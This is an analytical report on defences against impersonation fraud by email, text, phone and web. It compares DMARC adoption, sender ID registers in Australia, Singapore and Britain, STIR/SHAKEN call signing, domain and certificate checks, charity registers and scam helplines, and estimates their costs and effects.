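Valimail's *2026 State of DMARC Report* (2026) groups American local councils with federal agencies, states and courts. It finds that about half of the domains in this group enforce DMARC, under 6% have a policy of "none" and nearly 22% lack a valid record. These figures don't account for about a fifth of the domains.

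| Group | Have a record | Enforce |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government (AutoSPF, citing Valimail) | Not given | 92% |
| US government at all levels (Valimail) | About 78% | About half |
| French maritime organisations (*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*) | 71% | 40% |
| World's top 100 hospitals and clinics (Williams) | 65% | Not given |
| .org domains (DMARCguard) | 40.6% | Not given |

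Only the French figures come from a source with no obvious product to sell, and they cover just 129 organisations. A regulator could collect better figures itself because DMARC records are public. An official with a list of every hospital's domains could check them all in an afternoon and repeat the check each year.

Universities show why "reject" is a poor measure of success. Chest's *DMARC adoption report Jisc members*, on British universities and colleges, counts the 82.2% that are not at "reject" as unprotected. But 31.3% were at "quarantine", so about half were enforcing DMARC. In the United States, DMARCguard found records on 84% of .edu domains but only 18% at "reject". It suggests that forwarding by alumni keeps universities from moving to "reject", though they may be following the standard's advice.

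### Orders, mail providers' rules and voluntary uptake

Voluntary adoption of DMARC was slow. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) found it on 4.6% of domains and argued that adoption was low because a DMARC record brings little benefit until many other domains have one too. It suggested that governments or large mail providers might have to force sensitive domains, such as those of banks and agencies, to publish records, which both have since tried to do.

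In October 2017, Binding Operational Directive 18-01 required US federal civilian agencies to set their domains to "reject" within a year. The enforcement rate is 92% among federal domains and about half among all American government domains, which include those of states and towns that the order doesn't bind. Denmark also requires "reject" for all government authorities, according to Red Sift.

In 2024, Google and Yahoo began to require a DMARC record from anyone sending mail in bulk. EasyDMARC found that the share of popular domains with a record rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 47.7% in 2025. But the rules accept the setting "none", and many senders chose it. Berezin found that about 91,000 domains, a fifth of those with a record, had published only "none", with no address for reports. Such a record satisfies Google but doesn't stop a forgery or tell the owner about one. He also found that the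 share of records set to enforce DMARC fell by 0.44 percentage points in a month. EasyDMARC reports that the number of enforcing domains is growing, and both can be true if "none" records are growing faster.

The evidence therefore favours a binding order with a named setting and a deadline, but the comparison somewhat overstates the effect of orders. Federal agencies have IT departments that a town hall lacks. Over 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, enforce without such an order, so money and staff explain part of the federal result. An order to a small hospital that lacks both could well cause appointment emails to be lost. A government that wants small institutions to enforce should probably also pay for somebody to read their reports.

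The sums are modest. If the rollout takes 60 hours of staff time at $50 an hour, both assumed, it costs $3,000, mostly once.

### Whether enforcement reduces fraud

The mechanism works as designed against forged domains. If Ashby Hospital enforces it, patients' email providers will keep most forged bills out of their inboxes. It is much less certain that patients will lose less money as a result.

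The usual evidence doesn't show how many suspicious emails would have fooled anyone. Valimail tracked more than 2.5 billion of them for its customers in 2025, but that figure only counts messages. Red Sift credits the British centre's work with greatly reducing domain spoofing, but gives no number.

Fraudsters can also switch methods cheaply. A fake bill needs a phishing page, and the earlier budget already includes $10 for a domain to host it. The fraudster can send his email from that domain for nothing extra. His email then no longer benefits from the hospital's good reputation, and a provider's filters may be more likely to block messages from a domain registered last week, so enforcement probably still stops some fraud. But most emails in the phishing collection described earlier already came from addresses the attacker controlled.

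A regulator could test this at little cost by having its hospitals move to enforcement at different times. The hospitals would log every fake email patients report and note whether it used the hospital's exact domain. If reports of forged domains fall while total reports don't, the fraudsters have switched to other addresses.

Even perfect enforcement would not stop impersonation through the lookalike domains, misleading display names and hijacked accounts described earlier. According to the IETF standard, display-name attacks are increasingly common.

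### Logos in the inbox

BIMI (Brand Indicators for Message Identification) is meant to make authentication visible by showing the sender's logo beside the email. The sender must enforce DMARC, publish the logo in a particular format and, for Gmail, buy a certificate that links the logo to its owner. DMARCguard reports that Yahoo and Apple Mail treat the certificate as optional. Without one, a provider needs another way to tell whether the sender has a right to the logo.

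Only 0.4% of the 5.5 million domains in DMARCguard's scan had a BIMI record, and more than a quarter of those records were broken. Among the top 10,000 domains, 7.5% had a BIMI record.

Setting up the logo file and the DNS record takes a small charity a few hours. The certificate is the expensive part, and it normally requires a registered trademark, which many small charities don't have. At an assumed $1,200 a year, the certificate would use up 40 donations of $30. Under the earlier budget, a fraudster could clone 37 small institutions for the same amount.

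Donors would gain little from a BIMI logo at present. So few senders show one that donors have no reason to suspect a fake appeal without it. A small charity should start with DMARC enforcement, which BIMI requires anyway, and leave the certificate to organisations whose donors already expect to see a logo.

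## Proving who sent a text or made a call

A mail provider can look up the address an email comes from, but a text may show only a name, which usually nobody checks. ISPreview's *Ofcom Rejected More Effective Method of Blocking UK Messaging Scams* (2026) explains that companies that send texts in bulk fill in the sender field themselves. The recipient's phone displays whatever they typed.

Suppose Ashby County Hospital also texts appointment reminders, under the name "AshbyHosp". A fraudster with an account at a careless bulk texting company enters the same name as the sender and texts a fake bill. Phones group texts by sender name, so the bill appears under last month's genuine reminder. The Australian phone company iiNet warns customers about this on its help page *Text messages*. A patient who scrolls up to check the sender will find real messages, which makes the fake more convincing.

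### How a register works

A sender ID register reserves each name for the organisation entitled to it. Australia's is the newest, and the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the telecoms regulator, runs it. The process has four steps:

1. The hospital asks its phone company or texting supplier to register the name. ACMA (2025) opened registration on 30 November 2025.
2. The supplier checks the hospital's business number and its claim to the name. According to JD Supra's *Australia*, the name must match a registered business name, company name, trade mark or domain.
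3. Phone companies compare the name on each text with the register. If the name isn't there, they replace it with "Unverified". The same rule covers texts from abroad, as ACMA (2025) told foreign messaging firms.
4. The recipient's phone puts all "Unverified" texts in one thread.

Spain, Ireland, India and Singapore also require senders to register the names they text under. Some countries block texts sent under unregistered names, and others only label them. Blocking stops more fake texts, but it also stops reminders from any clinic that forgot to register.

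A register can't stop texts from a hijacked account, as at Mobile Commons, or from the fake cell towers described earlier.

### Singapore's register and the move to iMessage

Singapore has used a register for longer than Australia, and its phone companies label texts sent under unregistered names "Likely-SCAM". ISPreview reports that Singapore's regulator found a 64% fall in text scams after adopting the register, but gives neither the dates nor the number of cases. Even if the figure is right, it would miss fraudsters who moved to another channel.

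Academic research is of little help here. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers and found that most work on defences concerns software that detects scam texts, and much less concerns changes to the infrastructure.

In July 2024 Singapore's government agencies began texting the public under a single name, "gov.sg", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025). Citizens then had one name to remember instead of one for each agency. The ministry gives no count of fake government texts before and after the change, so the case for the single name is based on reasoning rather than measured results.

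The national totals have improved, according to Xinhua's *Singapore scam, cybercrime cases fall 17.9 pct in H1* (2026):

| Singapore, all scams | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 19,644 | 16,821 | −14.4% |
| Losses | S$500.2 million | S$410.6 million | −17.9% |

These totals include investment frauds and other scams that may never involve a text, so they can't show what the register achieved. Chua (2026) reports in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* that eight in ten victims handed over the money themselves.

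The register covers only ordinary texts. Apple's iMessage and the chat feature in Google Messages send messages over the internet, but phones show them alongside ordinary texts. Someone who trusts texts from "gov.sg" might therefore trust an iMessage account that uses the name, although no agency sends iMessages under it. By November 2025, the police had seen more than 120 cases in which fraudsters used these services to pose as SingPost, the postal company.

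On 24 November 2025 the police ordered Apple and Google to act within six days. Each company had to:

- stop accounts and group chats from showing names that imitate "gov.sg" or a government agency, or filter out their messages;
- hide the profile names of unknown senders, or show them less prominently than their phone numbers.

A company that ignores such an order without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each further day. Both companies said they would comply.

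The first measure protected only the government's names. Seven months later, fraudsters were using iMessage to pose as courier companies:

| Date of police notice, 2026 | What the police reported |
|---|---|
| 5 August | At least 251 cases since 24 June, with losses above S$1.2 million |
| 20 August | More than 30,000 iMessage accounts disrupted since June, with losses of about S$2.2 million |
| 2 September | Similar messages posing as the bank DBS and the shopping site Shopee |

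The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Impersonating Courier Companies Via Apple Imessage* (2026) describes how the fraud works. Fraudsters send a message from a foreign number or a random email address, saying that a parcel has an invalid address. They ask the recipient to reply "Y", probably because iMessage disables links from unknown senders until the recipient replies. The link leads to a copy of the courier's website, where the victim is asked to pay a small redelivery fee. Some victims also gave away a one-time password, which let the fraudsters add the victims' cards to Apple Pay or Google Pay.

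None of the three notices mentions fake "gov.sg" iMessages. This may be because the directives worked, or because fraudsters earn more from parcel scams. The second measure may also have worked as intended, since recipients could see a foreign number or a meaningless address. At least 251 people fell for the message anyway, perhaps because many were expecting a parcel.

Losses grew by S$1 million in the 15 days between the first two notices, after S$1.2 million in the first six weeks, though late reports could explain part of the rise. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Exploitation Of Apple Imessage By Scammers* (2026) gives the later figure. At the average rate up to 20 August, courier scams would cost about S$7 million in half a year, less than 2% of Singapore's scam losses. Fraud has clearly moved to iMessage, but the losses police have counted there are small compared with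 the S$90 million fall in all scam losses.

The fraudsters also adapted their message. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Impersonating Dbs And Shopee Via Imessage* (2026) describes a version that warns of a pending transaction and gives a hotline to call. A phone filter that disables links doesn't stop the recipient from calling that number.

### Australia's "Unverified" thread

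Australia began labelling texts from unregistered sender names on 1 July 2026. ACMA's *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026), published shortly before, reported that more than 17,000 names were registered and that Australians lost nearly A$18 million to text scams in 2025. Phone companies face penalties of up to A$250,000 for each breach of the rules, according to ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026). Organisations have no deadline for registering, and ACMA says it is labelling unregistered names instead of blocking them while the register grows.

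Both announcements came too early to include results. The register covered only half of 2026, so 2027 will be the first full year to compare with the A$18 million. By then ACMA will also need a figure for genuine texts labelled "Unverified".

The risk of mislabelling falls mainly on small organisations. ACMA's *Small businesses and community groups urged to act before SMS changes* (2026) lists dentists, GPs, schools and childcare centres among those that may not realise the rules apply to them. Fremantle Shipping News (2026) reported in June that many legitimate businesses had not yet registered. A volunteer group without a business number must use a separate process.

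Before July, a fake text could appear among a clinic's genuine ones. An unregistered clinic's genuine texts are now grouped with fake ones as "Unverified". ACMA advises anyone in doubt about an "Unverified" text not to reply or click on links, so a patient who follows that advice may miss a test result.

As a rough calculation, suppose the register prevents half of last year's losses, or A$9 million, and each genuine text wrongly ignored costs A$20 in fees or wasted time. The benefit would then be cancelled out by 450,000 ignored texts a year, about one for every 60 Australians. If true losses are several times the reported ones, as the American estimates suggest, that number rises in proportion. Registering a clinic's name is a small job by comparison, so ACMA could probably do the most good by pursuing the suppliers whose customers haven't registered.

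Even with registration, a text may carry a booking company's name as the sender instead of the clinic's. According to *Stronger SMS scam protection for your patients with Registered Sender ID*, from the Australian booking company HotDoc, patients will see "HotDoc" as the sender, with the practice's name in the message. Appointment reminders still come from a mobile number so that patients can reply. Dynamic Business points out that the rules don't cover texts from ordinary numbers, so a fraudster can buy a SIM card and write "Hi, this is your medical centre". Patients who are used to reminders from an unfamiliar mobile number have little reason to doubt it.

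### Britain's cheaper alternative

In July 2026 Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, decided against a compulsory register, although it accepted that one could work. It objected to the cost, especially for small businesses that would have to register "even though they are not likely to be spoofed by scammers". According to ISPreview, the Australian scheme costs the industry under 1% of its annual revenue.

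Ofcom's reasoning about small senders is weaker now that a fake clinic costs only about $32 under the earlier budget. If fraudsters start impersonating small institutions, those Ofcom spared the cost of registering will be among the least protected.

From 15 July 2027, the rules in Ofcom's *Combatting mobile messaging scams* (2026) will require mobile operators and bulk texting companies to check who their business customers are and whether the sender name fits the customer, and to have a policy on protected and generic names. *Ofcom consultation on new rules to combat mobile messaging scams*, by the law firm CMS, gives "0fcom" with a zero and "Customer Service" as examples of names such a policy would cover. The rules will cost a small charity almost nothing, but each operator or texting company does its own checking, so a fraudster needs to find only one that does it badly. With a central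 register of sender names, that company would also have to get the name past the register.

### Signed calls

Caller ID is as easy to forge as a sender name. Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) explains that each call has two numbers: a network number, which shows phone companies where the call came from, and a presentation number, which the recipient sees. A caller can set a different presentation number, often for a good reason. For example, a hospital with 300 extensions may want every call to show its switchboard number.

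American phone companies check the displayed number with a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which works as follows:

1. The company that puts the call on the network attaches a digital signature. It contains the caller's number and a grade, A, B or C, for how much the company knows about the caller.
2. The signature travels with the call through any companies in between.
3. The recipient's phone company verifies the signature and can use the grade to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

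*Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), defines the grades. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) shows how common each grade is. TransNexus sells call-authentication software and draws its data from calls its customers receive.

| Grade | What the signing company asserts | Share of calls received | Robocalls among them |
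|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It usually has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

A signature accompanied 54.8% of calls, the highest share TransNexus has recorded. The share in February was 44.5%, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026). The three grades add up to only 47.5%, so some signatures presumably had no readable grade.

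A C-graded call was about five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-graded one, so the grades are somewhat informative. But A-graded calls are so common that, on these figures, they account for about 39% of all graded robocalls. Robocalls also include legal calls, such as a school's snow-day message, and exclude fraudulent calls dialed by hand.

The first of the system's three large gaps is coverage. The signature survives only on networks that carry calls over the internet, and older equipment strips it out. In 2025 the largest American carriers signed 85% of the calls they exchanged, while smaller carriers signed 17.5% of theirs, according to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026). A rural hospital that uses a local phone company may well be calling its patients without a signature.

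Dishonest grades are a bigger problem, because phone companies grade their own customers. The FCC cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that forged the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and health care providers. More than half of the calls were graded A or B. The body that oversees the system can withdraw a company's right to sign calls, but it told FCC staff that the only permanent withdrawals it had made on its own initiative were for unpaid fees or missing revenue data. In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter rules for awarding an A and permanent removal for companies that break them.

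A genuine caller can also get a low grade when phone companies grade honestly. If one phone company issues a number and another places the call, the second normally can't grade the call higher than a B. The hospital in Sheridan, for example, uses an outside firm for some billing calls. If that firm shows the hospital's number but dials through its own phone company, its calls may get a lower grade than those of a fraudster who uses his own number.

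Even a correctly assigned A-level attestation proves only that the caller is authorized to use the number. FCC (2025) acknowledged that authentication often doesn't let people know who is calling, and proposed that phone companies also send a verified name. Without a verified name, a fraudster can rent a local number, get an A-level attestation and claim to be calling from the hospital.

### Foreign calls with domestic numbers

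A phone company can also catch forgeries by looking at where a call enters the country. A call from abroad that shows a British landline number is suspicious, because a landline is fixed to one place. When BT, the largest British phone company, began blocking such calls, it stopped up to a million a day in the first month. It later told Ofcom that it had received very few complaints about genuine calls being blocked.

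Ofcom's surveys suggest that people noticed the difference, though Ofcom had introduced other measures too. Between 2022 and 2026, the share of landline users who had received a suspicious call in the previous three months fell from 53% to 39%, and the share of mobile users fell from 40% to 32%.

Some of the fraudsters then switched to forging British mobile numbers. Phone companies couldn't block these as easily because real British customers also call home from abroad. In early 2026 Ofcom asked the mobile operators to compare the number of calls arriving from abroad under British mobile numbers with the number they knew their travelling customers had made. About six times as many calls arrived as those customers had made, and the ratio ranged from four to thirteen for individual operators. Some of the excess comes from legitimate internet phone services, but Ofcom thinks that tens or even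 hundreds of millions of calls a year use forged numbers.

From 15 July 2027, if a call from abroad shows a British mobile number, British phone companies should hide the number unless they can verify the call. They can verify most calls that travellers make on 4G and 5G networks, because those calls pass through the caller's home operator. They will also hide the numbers of genuine travellers calling on older networks. Oman, Poland and Saudi Arabia check directly with the home operator whether the customer is abroad, but Ofcom found that Britain has no similar system to build on.

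Hiding the number should help somewhat. In Ofcom's survey, 24% of people said they were likely to answer a call from an unknown British mobile number, and 17% a call from a withheld number. If people behave as they said, hiding the number would cut fraudsters' answered calls by about 30%. Showing an unfamiliar foreign number, which only 8% said they were likely to answer, would cut them by about two thirds.

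American regulators are also trying to restrict the supply of numbers. Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?* that the FCC voted in November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to US phone numbers.

### What a cloned voice changes

The earlier experiments suggest that people can't reliably recognise a cloned voice by ear. Sender registers and call signatures don't depend on the voice, so a perfect clone would do no better against them than a human impersonator.

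In the best-known American case, a caller sent 3,978 robocalls with an AI imitation of Joe Biden, then president, and a forged number. The phone company, Lingo Telecom, gave the calls an A, the highest caller ID rating, because its customer had vouched for the numbers. Lingo could have caught the forgery by checking who held the number, without analyzing the voice.

A clone is much more dangerous where no such check exists. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a victim who received a WhatsApp message with a senior official's photo, then joined a Zoom meeting with a deepfake of the prime minister. He transferred at least S$4.9 million, more than twice the police estimate for all the courier messages up to 20 August. Neither the register nor the November directives cover WhatsApp or Zoom. However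 good the video was, either of two facts would have exposed the fraud. The supposed official's email came from a public mail service, and Singapore's officials never ask anyone to transfer money by email or phone.

### What an institution should do, and in what order

An institution should start by registering its names, because this costs little and requires nothing of patients. Ashby Hospital would list every supplier that texts for it and have them all use one name. Registration protects less where it is voluntary, as in Britain, because fake texts from unregistered names carry no warning. The hospital should also ask its phone company which grade its calls get, and give its billing contractor's phone company proof that the contractor may use the hospital's number.

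The hospital should then remove links from its texts. If a text says only "You have a new bill. Log in to your account as usual," a fraudster has nothing to copy except the hospital's name. The hospital shouldn't replace the link with a phone number, because fraudsters can fake that too, as they did with the DBS hotline.

Suppose Ashby texts 20,000 bills a year, averaging $150, and dropping the links leads a fifth of the patients to pay 30 days later. At 6% interest, the delay would cost the hospital about $3,000. By comparison, the 3,300 hours that patients would spend phoning to verify the bills, as estimated earlier, are worth about $66,000 at $20 an hour. But if 1% of bills then went unpaid, the hospital would lose another $30,000, so it should try the change at one clinic first.

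Next, an institution should use fewer channels. ACMA's *Sending text messages with your business or organisation name* notes that customers who know an organisation uses only one registered name can be wary of everything else. But customers of the Singapore courier NinjaVan can rule out very little, because it may contact them by registered text, phone, WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger or Telegram. In Britain, an institution can also put numbers that only receive calls on Ofcom's Do Not Originate list, and phone companies will block calls that appear to come from them. A hospital's main enquiry line is a good candidate if staff call out from another number.

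The last step is for the institution to publish what it will never ask, once it has made sure the list is true. Ashby can't promise never to text payment links while a forgotten contractor still sends them. Once Ashby can make that promise, the promise also protects patients on WhatsApp and video calls, which registers and signatures don't cover. Singapore's police list four things that government officials never do by phone or email: ask for a money transfer, ask for bank login details, ask people to install apps from unofficial stores, or transfer a call to the police or another official.

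A company's promise never to ask for money is less useful when there are exceptions. The courier J&T Express can say that it never charges for redelivery, so customers can tell at once that a request for a redelivery fee is fake. But delivery drivers in general may still ask for money when a parcel is cash on delivery or has tax owing, so a customer expecting a parcel from abroad has to work out whether one of these exceptions applies.

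## Finding the real institution: websites, registers and call-back lines

The usual advice to look an institution up independently works only if people reach the real one. Fraudsters try to prevent that by buying search adverts, registering similar web addresses and copying official websites.

### What the padlock and the address prove

Web browsers used to show a padlock beside the address of any site that had a certificate, a small signed file that lets the browser encrypt the connection. To get an ordinary certificate, an applicant only has to prove control of the address, for example by placing a file on the site. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, checks this automatically and charges nothing. A fraudster who controls a lookalike address can therefore get a certificate as easily as a hospital can. The certificate stops outsiders from reading what a visitor types, but it doesn't identify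 who runs the site.

Google removed the padlock from its Chrome browser in 2023, after a study in which only 11% of participants understood exactly what it meant. Some official advice is still misleading. A banner on the website of the FTC (2026) tells visitors that the "https" in an address "ensures that you are connecting to the official website". That is true only if they have already checked the rest of the address.

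The ending of an address can prove more, provided that somebody vets the applicants.

| Ending | Who can get it |
|---|---|
| .gov | American federal, state, local and tribal government bodies |
| .edu | Accredited American colleges and universities |
| .gov.uk | British public bodies |
| .nhs.uk | Organisations in Britain's National Health Service |
| .com, .org | Anyone |

An American town that wants a .gov address applies to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA checks that the applicant is a government body and that a senior official approved the request, and it doesn't charge for the address. A hospital that belongs to a county government may qualify, but a private hospital or a charity can't.

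A missing .gov address is weak evidence that a government site is fake, because many towns still use .com or .org. Whittaker (2026) notes in *Phony visa application and passport sites face U.S. government crackdown* that some genuine immigration portals have also run on other domains or through outside companies.

People also have to read the address correctly. The FTC got registrars to take down 13 websites that impersonated it, including ftc.reportfraud.tech and reporfraud-ftc-gov.online. The FTC's real reporting site is reportfraud.ftc.gov. All three addresses contain nearly the same words, but ownership depends on the last two parts, or the last three with an ending such as .gov.uk. The FTC owns ftc.gov, while anyone could have bought reportfraud.tech. Someone who knows this rule can check an address in a few seconds, but a phone may show only part of a long one.

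### Certificates that carry a name

A stricter kind of certificate also names the organisation. Browsers used to display that name prominently beside the address. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll incorporated a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and got a valid certificate in that name, although the payment firm Stripe had nothing to do with it. Chrome and Firefox stopped displaying the names prominently in 2019, after Google's experiments found that people behaved much the same without them.

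The EU is trying again with qualified website certificates. An issuer under government supervision verifies the organisation's legal identity, and a 2024 regulation requires browsers to recognise these certificates and show the identity in a user-friendly way. Many security researchers objected to the draft, arguing that a badly run or compliant issuer could help a government intercept web traffic.

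The more ordinary problem is that patients may not recognize a legal name. The three Pennsylvania hospitals that send bills from the domain rs-enotice, for example, could use a page whose certificate correctly names a contractor that patients haven't heard of. Patients would also have to notice when a name was missing, and the earlier experiments suggest they won't.

Software can compare addresses more reliably than people. From 1 July 2026, users of Singpass, Singapore's national login, could start replacing passwords with passkeys, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). It works like this:

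1. The user's phone creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private one and registers the public one with Singpass.
2. At each login, the phone uses its private key to answer a request from the site, after the user confirms with a fingerprint, face or passcode.
3. The phone does this only on the genuine Singpass domain. On a copy, nothing happens, and the user has no password to give away.

Passkeys were available at first only to iPhone users on mobile browsers. The older login methods remain, so a fake page can still prompt for a texted code. Passkeys also don't protect a patient who types a card number into a fake payment page, because she never logs in.

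### Sixty-eight thousand toll domains

The FBI linked more than 59,000 complaints in 2024 to scams about unpaid road tolls. *Infrastructure Patterns in Toll Scam Domains* (Munny, Alam and colleagues, 2025) examined 67,907 web domains behind such scams, which Oklahoma officials had verified by hand using public reports and their own investigations. The study gives thetollroads-paytoll.world as an example, a fake of the genuine thetollroads.com.

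One registrar, Dominet (HK), sold 72.9% of the fraudsters' domains, and NameSilo and Gname together sold another 18.9%. Five endings, .xin, .top, .vip, .world and .win, accounted for 86.9% of the domains, while 1.3% ended in .com. More than half of the domains dated from the first three months of 2025, including 24,342 from February.

Oklahoma found some of the domains by watching hosting locations it already knew, so its list may exaggerate the concentration. Still, a phone company that blocked texts with links to domains using those five endings would have stopped most of these fakes, and probably few genuine American bills. Fraudsters could then switch to other endings, though they might have to pay more.

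Munny and colleagues also tested whether registration details could predict which domains a registrar or registry would suspend. Their model used only whether the domain had one of the five endings and whether it came from one of the three registrars. It was right 80.4% of the time, which the researchers present as a useful early warning.

That figure is much less impressive than it looks. The study's rank statistics imply that about 79% of the domains were suspended, so a program that always answered "suspended" would have been right just as often. The model caught 92.3% of the suspended domains but, on these figures, correctly classified only about a third of those that stayed active. The chance that it ranked a random suspended domain above a random active one was 63.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

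The data also contained no genuine domains, so a model trained on it can't help a registrar tell whether a new customer is a fraudster or a legitimate business. Munny and colleagues plan to compare scam domains with genuine ones in later work.

Even if registrars suspend most scam domains, they may act too late for victims. A scammer can recover the $10 cost of a domain in an afternoon, so regulators should ask registrars how many hours pass between the first complaint and the suspension. Singapore's figures don't show this delay either. Its authorities disrupted more than 52,200 scam websites in the first half of 2026, up from 30,200 a year earlier, and its software examines over 600,000 sites a day. The Singapore Police Force's brief credits this work with preventing millions of visits a month, but doesn't report how many people reached the sites before they were disrupted.

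### Search results that fraudsters buy

People who don't know an institution's address usually search for it, and anyone can pay to appear at the top of the results. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized a database of stolen bank passwords. According to investigators, criminals bought adverts on Google and Bing that imitated those of real banks. Customers who clicked reached a fake bank page that recorded their logins, which the criminals then used on the real bank's site.

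The FBI identified at least 19 victims, including at least two companies. They lost about $14.6 million, an average of about $770,000 each, out of roughly $28 million that the criminals tried to take. The full loss may be larger, because the server held the logins of thousands of people. A passkey would have stopped this method, because the criminals needed a password that worked elsewhere.

The passport case involves much smaller sums per person. On 22 October 2026 the FTC announced a lawsuit against the companies GovAssist and Entry and their owner, Scott Zuckerman. Diaz (2026), in *Lawsuit Filed Against Two Companies for Alleged Passport Service Scams*, reports the agency's allegations:

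- The companies bought Google adverts for searches such as "passport renewal", which appeared above the State Department's own site.
- They collected more than $40 million from over 300,000 people from October 2023, or about $133 each.
- Entry advertised services "from $89", but the cheapest package cost $148 with shipping, before the government's own fees.
- Many customers received only forms that the government gives away free.

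No court has yet ruled on these claims. If they are true, a customer renewing a passport paid the companies about as much as the government's $130 fee, and then had to pay the government too.

An ordinary call-back check could easily fail here. A customer who called the number on the site would reach the company, which would presumably confirm the order, and her bank would see a card payment to the business she meant to pay.

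Whittaker describes another customer who applied for a British visa through the first search result. The site belonged to UK Visa Portal, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, which later exposed the passports, selfies and personal details of thousands of applicants. So a fake or misleading site can harm people who never dispute the fee.

The FBI (2025) advises people looking for its complaint site to type the address and to skip "sponsored" results, which it says usually come from imitators. Real banks advertise too, so the advice will sometimes steer people past a genuine link. But scrolling past an advert takes almost no effort, and it would have protected the bank customers. Skipping adverts doesn't help when an imitator's site ranks first in the unpaid results.

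A hospital could buy search adverts for its own name. Assuming 10,000 patients a year click the advert while searching for Ashby County Hospital's payment page, at $0.50 a click, the hospital would pay $5,000 a year to reach people who were already looking for it. The FTC has asked for public comment on whether its impersonation rule should address platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams.

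### Charity registers

A donor who doubts an appeal can look the charity up. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, offers an online search of tax-exempt organisations. An entry gives the charity's name, location and tax number, often with copies of its tax returns. Most states also require charities to register before they ask residents for money.

The Charity Commission keeps the register of charities for England and Wales, where most charities must register once their income passes £5,000 a year. The register lists their trustees, accounts and contact details. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own registers.

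A missing entry doesn't prove fraud. Churches and very small groups needn't apply to the IRS, and a British village charity may be too small to have to register. A disaster fund may start collecting before any register lists it.

A register entry also doesn't prove that the page a donor is looking at belongs to the charity. A fraudster can copy a real charity's name and registration number onto a fake page, and a donor who looks up the number will find a charity in good standing. Someone who looked up the Center Point fire department after the Texas floods would at best have learned that it existed.

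Occasionally a register entry is false. In 2022 The New York Times reported that the IRS had approved 76 fake charities that shared a mailbox, some with names resembling those of famous charities.

Registers are more useful as directories. The donor should find the charity in the register, take the web address or phone number from its entry, and use that to donate. This is easier in England and Wales, where the entry lists contact details, than in the US, where the IRS search may give a web address only inside the charity's tax return.

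A regulator could shorten the check by adding each charity's official donation page to its register entry. Charities would have to confirm the address every year, because a charity that closes or changes its name may let its old domain lapse, and anyone can then buy it. If this took five minutes for each of the roughly 170,000 charities in England and Wales, the total would be about 14,000 hours a year. Donors would still have to open the register, but they would no longer have to guess which of several pages was real.

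### Singapore's 1799 line

People in Singapore who suspect a scam can call a single short number, 1799. The National Crime Prevention Council relaunched its helpline under that number in September 2024. The line used to be open from 9am to 5pm on weekdays and is now open 24 hours a day, every day. Mothership's *Daily calls to S'pore ScamShield helpline increase from 30 to 700* (2025) reports that it also moved to larger premises to fit more staff.

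The line handled over 128,000 calls and online chats in its first year, and about 80% of callers wanted to know whether something was a scam, according to the National Crime Prevention Council's *1st Anniversary of the 1799 ScamShield Helpline* (2025). By August 2026 the total had passed 310,000 calls, with about 500 a day.

Mothership describes two calls that prevented losses. In one, a woman was driving to hand S$38,000 to a fake police officer when she rang 1799. The agent calmed her and persuaded her to drive to a police station instead. In the other, a man had withdrawn S$40,000 and believed an "undercover officer" was waiting downstairs to collect it.

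The line therefore helps some people greatly, but the national figures can't show how many:

| First half of | Government impersonation cases | Losses | Helpline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | S$67.2 million | Office hours |
| 2025 | 1,772 | S$132.9 million | All hours |
| 2026 | 1,363 | S$90.8 million | All hours |

Cases tripled after the line expanded, then fell by 23%. Neither change shows whether the line worked. To find out, the council could advertise 1799 heavily in some districts before others and compare their losses. It could also ring a sample of callers a month later and ask what they did.

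The sources give no budget for the line, so this is a rough estimate. If a call takes ten minutes, agents spend half their time on calls, and an hour of their work costs S$30, each call costs S$10. At 500 calls a day, the line would cost about S$5,000 a day, or S$1.8 million a year. The average government impersonation case in early 2026 cost the victim S$66,643. On these assumptions, the line would prevent losses equal to its cost if it stopped 28 such cases a year, about 1% of the number reported. The money at stake for the two callers above would have covered 16 days of the line's cost.

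However, a helpline can judge a call only by whether it fits the pattern of a known scam. An agent who hears about an undercover officer collecting cash knows that it is a fraud, but can't tell whether a clinic really sent a S$60 bill with a payment link. A phone app can have the same weakness. People have used the government's ScamShield app to check suspicious numbers and messages 2.88 million times, but it may not list a scammer's new number, and it can't confirm that a particular clinic sent a particular text.

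### Britain's 159 line and confirmation by app

Stop Scams UK, an industry body, launched the British phone number 159 in 2021 to connect people with their banks. Someone who gets a worrying call about an account can hang up, dial 159 and choose their bank from a menu. The bank can then check the account to see whether one of its staff rang. The line never calls anyone, so a call that appears to come from 159 is fake.

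The number is short enough to remember and nobody else can buy it, which makes it hard to copy. But it doesn't help a patient with a suspicious hospital bill or a customer whose bank hasn't joined.

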